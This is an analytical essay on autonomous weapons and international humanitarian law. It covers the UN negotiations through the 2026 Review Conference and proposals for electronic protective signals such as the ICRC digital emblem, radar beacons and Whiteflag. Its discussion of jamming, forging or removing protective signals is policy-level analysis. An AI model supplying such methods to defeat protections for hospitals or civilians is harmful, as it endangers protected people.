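The best-known defence of such weapons compares them with soldiers. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. The attacks in Kunduz and Gaza show that people misidentify those in front of them even with video and plenty of time. The argument is stronger when the comparison is with artillery, because a shell landing among the 50 people in the example cannot distinguish whom to spare, while the imperfect recognizer would spare 45.

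The ICRC replies that only humans can reliably judge the context of a gesture. This is the weaker part of its case, because the ICRC does not compare human and machine error rates, and people under fire are not very reliable either. If machines proved better at judging context, the argument would be much less convincing.

Its argument that the user must make the legal judgment at activation is harder to answer. A person's status can change several times in the hour after activation, whereas a commander can count on a tank still being a tank. The commander can rely only on the recognizer to detect those changes, and has little reason to trust it without an error rate measured in similar conditions.

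The comparison with soldiers also leaves out what happens after the weapon holds fire. Infantry can disarm people who surrender and lead them away, but a flying munition can only leave them where they are, possibly with a rifle within reach, so its user has more reason to regret sparing them. As with minimally-just AI, the comparison with artillery holds only if commanders don't start attacking places they would otherwise have spared.

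Arkin's argument is a good reason to keep studying recognition, but it doesn't justify fielding anti-personnel autonomous weapons now, because the evidence it depends on is missing.

### What the UN panel reported about Libya

In its final report of March 2021, the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya described what many news outlets took to be the first autonomous attack on people. In 2020, forces of the government in Tripoli were pursuing the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, had hunted down these troops and their supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

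The panel's report establishes much less than the headlines suggested. The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not identify a strike in which one had chosen a person by itself, or name anyone killed that way. An operator may have picked each target. The report also doesn't show that the weapon failed to recognize a surrender. The troops were retreating, and a retreating soldier who has not surrendered is still a lawful target.

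The ICRC cites the passage as evidence of growing interest in offensive autonomous weapons. In the same paper, it describes current practice as the use of autonomous weapons against objects, so it evidently does not treat Libya as a confirmed case of their use against people.

### The draft rules and the ICRC's two additions

From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts worked on what it called elements of an instrument, leaving open whether the result would be a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group's working draft as of 18 December, would forbid using "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), the CCW's term, to attack civilians or civilian objects. It doesn't mention the wounded, people who are surrendering, medical units or protective emblems. It mentions combatants only in a general clause that keeps everyone under the protection of established custom, humanity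 and public conscience.

These people would still have been protected, because the draft also requires all use to comply with IHL. But an engineer who used the draft as a checklist would find civilians listed and no instruction to test whether the weapon avoids attacking someone with their hands up. The closest provision is a general requirement for testing, including realistic simulations.

The draft also restricted these weapons to "military objects", a looser phrase than "military objectives by nature". By July 2026 this restriction had been removed. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called on states to restore it with the stricter wording and to add a ban on targeting people.

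The proposed ban covers developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The proposed ban also covers any weapon whose target profile otherwise represents people. This second part matters because a designer could claim that a profile describes a rifle and not the soldier carrying it. A rifle is arguably a military objective by nature, so the limit on targets might not be enough to stop such a weapon.

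The ICRC also has reasons other than recognition errors for proposing the ban. It expects that police and security forces would also acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also obtain or modify the weapons. Even a perfect recognizer would not solve this problem, because whoever captured a weapon could remove the recognizer.

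Both additions together would still allow weapons that search for tanks and troop carriers. Such weapons could kill a tank crew who had climbed out to surrender, or strike an armoured ambulance. The ICRC's proposed limits on area and duration would reduce these dangers, as would a supervisor able to call off the strike.

### Objections and the Group's final report

Despite these omissions, the ICRC urged states to adopt the July draft as a basis for treaty negotiations. It asked them above all to preserve the definition, the measures on human judgement and control, and the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable.

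IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries forced several safeguards out of the UN text on AI weapons, including human review of targets selected by AI. That review may be the last chance for anyone to notice that a targeted person is trying to surrender. 谭's Xinhua dispatch about the same report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that they also removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a reference to ethical considerations. The two countries made these changes on the final day, in a closed meeting without UN cameras or civil society observers. Each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

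The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A revised draft had circulated only the day before, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also found that the report understated the Group's progress, but considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

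Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition. It said that existing law applies, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that autonomous weapons could have large humanitarian advantages. Türkiye, which had reservations about the report, told the United Nations that the report's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control, and that the Group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

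These objections apply to new rules of any kind. Russia gave no separate reason for allowing autonomous weapons to target people, and did not address how such a weapon would recognize a surrender. Russia's claim about humanitarian advantages resembles Arkin's, and both lack evidence.

### The Review Conference in November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which could have opened treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

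At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The ICRC's two proposals are a prohibition and a restriction, so the new mandate no longer explicitly provides for the kind of rule either would need.

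States agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus but did not settle whether it will be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for the weak result, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes it to opposition from large arms producers. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. On 3 December its law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls on states to revisit the proposal for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

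Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 mine ban this way, after CCW members had agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could well begin without them too.

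## Electronic signals of protection and the digital emblem

A hospital or an ambulance could signal its protected status by radio, so that a weapon would not have to rely on finding a red cross in a camera image. Radio also works in darkness and through smoke. The law has allowed such signals for decades. The best-known new signal, the ICRC's digital emblem, is meant for computers, and adapting it to weapons in flight would take much more work.

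### The signals in Additional Protocol I

*IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, by ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati, reports that by the 1970s the ICRC no longer thought a visual emblem could protect effectively by itself. Additional Protocol I therefore lets medical units and transports use "distinctive signals" as well. Its first annex describes a flashing blue light, a radio message that opens with the urgency call "PAN PAN", and a code that a transponder sends in reply to radar. If there is no time to paint an emblem on a temporary medical aircraft, its crew may use the signals alone. Some medical ships and aircraft use these signals today.

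These signals were designed for people. A radar operator who recognizes the code can call off an attack, but an autonomous weapon would need a receiver and an instruction to hold fire. The Harpy already detects radar transmitters, so its makers could perhaps add a protected code to its library, if its receiver covers the right frequency. The SMArt 155 would need new hardware. The blue light would be a poor reason to abort an attack, because other vehicles may also use one unless the warring parties agree to reserve it. None of these signals proves who sent it, since anyone with a radio can say "PAN PAN".

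### What the digital emblem is for

The digital emblem adds that proof for computer systems. It is meant to spare hospitals and aid organizations from cyber operations such as deleting patient records or interfering with medical equipment. Hackers have reached the ICRC's own data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, according to Geneva Solutions' *ICRC launches a digital emblem*. Microsoft's statement of support for the project, *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, stresses that the emblem creates no new legal protection and does not replace cybersecurity.

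After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out its format and rules. For a hospital that wants to protect the server holding its patient records, it would work roughly like this:

1. The hospital creates a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a public key, which lets anyone check those signatures.
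2. An authority, such as the country's health ministry, signs an endorsement. This links the public key to the hospital and confirms that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to certain addresses or limit how long each emblem lasts.
3. The hospital signs the emblem, a short text that gives the server's domain name or numerical address, the issuer, and the start and expiry times. Linker's sample emblem lasts 31 days.
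4. The hospital publishes the emblem and the endorsement in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names into numerical addresses.
5. A military hacker who is considering an attack on the server looks up its name. Software then checks the signatures and dates, whether the emblem covers this server, and whether the hacker's side trusts any of the keys.

Checking a digital emblem has eight possible results, from "unsigned" to "endorsed" by an authority whose key the attacker trusts. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem supported only by an unknown key. An army will readily trust its own government's key, but the servers it attacks will mostly be in enemy territory, where the enemy's ministry has signed the endorsement. Partly for this reason, ADEM allows several endorsements, so a neutral state or an aid organization could also vouch for a hospital.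 Organizations must also record a fingerprint of their main keys in the public logs of website certificates. They then can't deny having used a key or show different keys to different people.

### Why checking must not reveal the attacker

People in a hospital can't tell when a pilot looks at the cross on its roof, but a digital check for an emblem could leave a trace. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, warn that people could then misuse emblems to detect attackers. Attackers who feared detection would skip the check, so the emblem would not protect anyone from them.

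DNS helps hide who is checking for an emblem. A computer usually sends its query to a shared server, which finds the answer and keeps a copy for later users. The hospital may see that a query about its emblem came from a large internet provider's server, but not which customer made it. DNS provides less concealment when the name is rarely looked up.

Fainchtein and colleagues also require that a hospital can remove its emblem without leaving evidence that it ever had one, since an emblem may attract deliberate attacks. A hospital might prove that its emblem was available during an attack, but it can't prove that the attacker looked it up, because a system that recorded lookups would also reveal the attacker. This secrecy makes it harder to hold attackers to account.

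Emblems can also be misused to cover devices that aren't entitled to protection. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes two ways to do this: copying an emblem file to an unauthorized device, and routing an unprotected device's traffic through a protected one. ADEM limits copying because each emblem names its server, but rerouting traffic would still work. The proposed remedy is for the protected device to generate fresh proof of its status each time instead of showing a fixed emblem.

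### Where the standards work stands

On 31 October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes the states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted Resolution 2 by consensus. The resolution encourages the ICRC to keep consulting states about a digital emblem, but does not give the emblem legal force.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that writes internet standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. Under its charter, published on the IETF page *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group is to produce a list of requirements, an architecture and a protocol, strictly in that order. In July 2026 the group was still revising the requirements, the only draft that IETF records listed as adopted. ADEM was an individual proposal that the group had not adopted.

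The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is preparing a report on how its work could fit with the IETF's. ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* (2025) gives January 2028 as the target date.

The ICRC launched Phase II of the Digital Emblem Project in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the ITU and Microsoft among its partners. Phase II is meant to make the emblem usable in practice, but La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that ADEM was still a prototype and that nobody had settled who would certify humanitarian organizations. Once the standards are ready, states would still have to write the emblem into IHL.

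### Whether it covers physical objects

The July 2026 requirements draft defines an "asset" broadly enough to include a place or a thing. Some of its proposed uses involve marking physical objects, such as diplomatic pouches and shipments of hazardous waste. A proposed use for civil aviation comes close to what a weapon would need, because the emblem would carry an aircraft's flight plan and current location.

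For the protective emblems of IHL, however, the draft covers only digital services. The charter is narrower in requiring every emblem to identify its asset by a domain name. For now, it also excludes discovery by QR code, Bluetooth or other short-range methods. An ADEM emblem can therefore protect a hospital's patient records, but a weapon overhead cannot connect that emblem with the building below, because the building has no domain name that the weapon's sensors can read.

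Fainchtein and colleagues insist that the limits of one use must not restrict later ones, and that the general architecture must not depend on internet access. Someone could therefore use the same architecture to build a physical version. It would have to link the signature to a location, reach the weapon by radio, and stop the weapon from firing.

### A beacon that stops a weapon in flight

Hinck and colleagues have designed a scheme with all of these functions for hospitals and other fixed sites. A radar beacon on the site constantly transmits its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to compare the site's position with its own. It then checks a database to see whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is genuine. Finally, it queries a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag at the site, a chip that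 replies by radio with stored data. When the reply arrives, the weapon abandons the attack and steers away.

The curve of the Earth limits the beacon's direct radar signal to about $4.12(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2})$ kilometres, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the transmitter and receiver in metres. With a ten-metre mast and a missile flying 50 metres above flat ground, the limit is 42 kilometres, which the missile would cover in almost three minutes at 250 metres a second. Hills and buildings would shorten the range. Hinck and colleagues count on up to 30 seconds of communication before impact and suggest that people might use the time to evacuate, but evacuating a ward full of patients that quickly seems hopeless.

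A tag's range limits how long an approaching weapon has to get a reply and turn away. Some battery-powered tags work over several kilometres, but others reach only a few metres. With a one-kilometre range, a missile flying at 250 metres a second would have four seconds, and a munition flying at 50 metres a second would have 20.

Requiring every check to succeed also makes the scheme fragile. If the beacon, database and tag each worked 90% of the time, independently, all three would work only 73% of the time (0.9³), and more than a quarter of marked hospitals would be unprotected. If any two were enough, 97% would be protected, though an enemy would have fewer checks to fake. Hinck and colleagues suggest bringing in a human when one signal is missing, but that needs a radio link to the weapon.

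As work on the digital emblem highlights, a weapon that queries a database and then a tag reveals that it is approaching, which few commanders would accept. A signed one-way broadcast looks more promising because the weapon would only have to listen, which would not reveal its approach. The weapon could carry the authorities' public keys and check the signature without a database.

Even in this simpler version, a standard digital certificate would take too long to send over a slow radio channel. Hinck and colleagues put its size at one to two kilobytes. At 1,000 bits a second, two kilobytes take about 16 seconds to send, during which the missile flies four kilometres. The designers would need a faster channel or a much smaller certificate.

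### Tagging every weapon and sparing everyone else

Ambulances and medics move, so a database of fixed positions can't protect them, and a medic can't carry a radar beacon. Hinck and colleagues suggest putting an RFID tag on every handheld weapon in the world. An autonomous weapon would then treat anyone not carrying a tagged weapon as protected.

If a weapon needed positive evidence that a target was lawful before attacking, as international humanitarian law demands, people without an emblem would no longer be at a disadvantage.

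But a fighter could pull the tag off a rifle, or wrap it in metal to block the signal, and the weapon would classify the fighter as a civilian. Hinck and colleagues do not address this. They do discuss the danger that an enemy could use the tags to find and track soldiers, but doubt that the tags would add much to existing ways of doing so. Fighters would therefore have two reasons to remove their tags: to avoid being tracked and to avoid being attacked. Once enough of them had done so, the other side would start attacking untagged people again, and civilians would lose the protection the scheme promised.

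Makers could build guns that fire only with a working tag, but an army would be unlikely to want a rifle that a broken chip could disable. This also would not help with weapons already in circulation, which would all need tags.

A tag also shows where a rifle is but doesn't show whether its owner is still fighting. A wounded soldier may be lying on a tagged rifle, and medics may lawfully carry light weapons. Hinck and colleagues propose software that would recognize wounded or surrendering soldiers from the movement of their tags. Their evidence is a study that detected unusual behaviour among elderly people at home, in conditions very different from those on a battlefield.

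### Reaching the crew before launch

Two other proposals are meant to get information to armed forces earlier. Whiteflag is a free, open protocol for messages about protected sites, emergencies and surrender. Devitt and colleagues, one of whom helped develop Whiteflag, explain that it stores messages on a blockchain, a shared record that is copied across many computers and very hard to alter. Opposing armies and aid organizations could all use Whiteflag without any of them controlling it. Senders can encrypt messages so that only trusted parties can read them. Whiteflag has been tested to level 5 of 9 on a standard scale of technical readiness, which means it works but still needs trials in realistic operations.

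Devitt and colleagues envisage sending Whiteflag messages to smart weapons as well as to people, but Whiteflag seems better suited to people. It can use the Bitcoin blockchain, among others, which adds a block of records roughly every ten minutes. A munition flying at 50 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in that time. Other blockchains are faster, but the weapon still needs a connection. If the connection fails, Whiteflag can record what information was available where and update the copies later, which is more useful for investigating an attack than for protecting a hospital during one.

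The second proposal would connect aid organizations directly to the AI systems that armed forces use to analyse surveillance data. At present, aid organizations often email their locations. In Syria, the UN's humanitarian office has passed such reports to the warring parties since 2014 without checking them, and errors in the reports give armies an excuse to ignore them. Under the proposal, the military system would verify who sent a report, compare the location with satellite images and other intelligence, and confirm to the sender that it had accepted the data.

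That confirmation would have helped World Central Kitchen, whose details never reached the drone operator, but it wouldn't have been enough unless the same data also appeared on the operator's screen. The proposal's main advantage for autonomous weapons is that neither the hospital nor the weapon needs new equipment. The crew of a SMArt 155 could see a newly reported clinic before firing the shell, but not one that opened afterward.

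Aid organizations have reason to hesitate, because they depend on being seen as neutral and would be supplying information to one side's intelligence system. Armies would be exposing that system to hackers and false data. The proposal's supporters answer that humanitarian principles must govern the design, rather than military wishes, and that armies have a legal duty to obtain better information about relief workers.

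### Jamming, forgery and exposure

| System | Without a connection | A likely way to fake it | Who learns the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar beacon and tag | The weapon cannot finish its checks | Capture a genuine transmitter | Anyone with a suitable receiver |
| Whiteflag | Users rely on their last copy | Send a false report from a trusted account | Everyone, or only trusted parties if encrypted |
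| Notification interface | The crew relies on its last copy | Steal an aid organization's login | The armed force receiving the report |

If a weapon may strike when it receives no signal, anyone who jams the beacon removes the protection it gives the hospital, and an army jamming enemy drones might do so by accident. Requiring the weapon to hold fire without a signal would let a jammer protect every tank in the area, so armies would almost certainly allow it to strike. Hinck and colleagues name deliberate jamming as a weakness but offer no technical remedy. They propose transmitting on several frequencies to cope with distance and bad weather, which might also defeat a jammer that blocks only one frequency.

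Digital signatures make forgery harder, but a valid signature only proves who vouched for a site. A government can falsely vouch for a military headquarters, and soldiers can put a captured ambulance's transmitter on a tank. Hinck and colleagues admit that the temptation to misuse a digital emblem would be greater than with a painted one, since a false signal could stop an attack automatically. Even if the signal only pauses the attack for human review, the defenders have time to shoot the weapon down.

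One proposal would let a central authority, perhaps the ICRC, revoke misused emblems, including all those of an offending side. Revoking all of them would leave that side's genuine hospitals without a signal, although the law would still protect them. D'Cunha and Vignati reject central control, arguing that each competent authority should decide when and where to display its emblems. Short-lived signatures might be a better compromise, because a stolen transmitter would stop working after a day or so without any central body having to act.

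A city hospital reveals little by broadcasting its position, but a field hospital may reveal the troops nearby. A commander might therefore switch the beacon off, just as some commanders cover a painted cross. Hinck and colleagues recommend only short-range tags for ambulances, which reduce exposure but give a weapon less time to react. Whiteflag has the opposite problem to ADEM, whose emblems can be removed. Nobody can delete a message from Whiteflag's blockchain, so old locations become readable if an encryption key leaks.

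### Old weapons, people without transmitters and deliberate attacks

Hinck and colleagues would require armies to retrofit older weapons with receivers or retire them, but they question whether all manufacturers and governments would comply. Armed forces already equip aircraft and ships with radio systems that identify friends, which protect their own side. With a protective beacon, however, an army pays for receivers that mostly save people on the other side. A treaty could require the receivers, but it would have to cover small workshops that build drones as well as large arms companies.

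People without transmitters would gain least from electronic signals. For them, Hinck and colleagues rely instead on cameras and posture recognition. Devitt and colleagues suggest that soldiers could surrender by beacon or text message, and think this might have saved Iraqi lives in the 1991 Gulf War. This could help a unit that still has a working radio and time to use it, but it does little for someone who has just lost consciousness. A false message could also lure the other side into an ambush, and Devitt and colleagues accept that new laws may be necessary to prevent such abuse.

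Electronic signals cannot stop an attacker who wants to hit a hospital. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times evidence that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked protected medical facilities, and Hinck and colleagues note that attackers have struck sites whose coordinates they had received. D'Cunha and Vignati compare the digital emblem to a lighthouse, which makes something visible but does not control how others respond. Electronic signals could at least make it harder to call such an attack a mistake. Whiteflag's permanent record could show that the information was available, and a weapon's log could show that the weapon had received the signal, if the attacker handed the log over.
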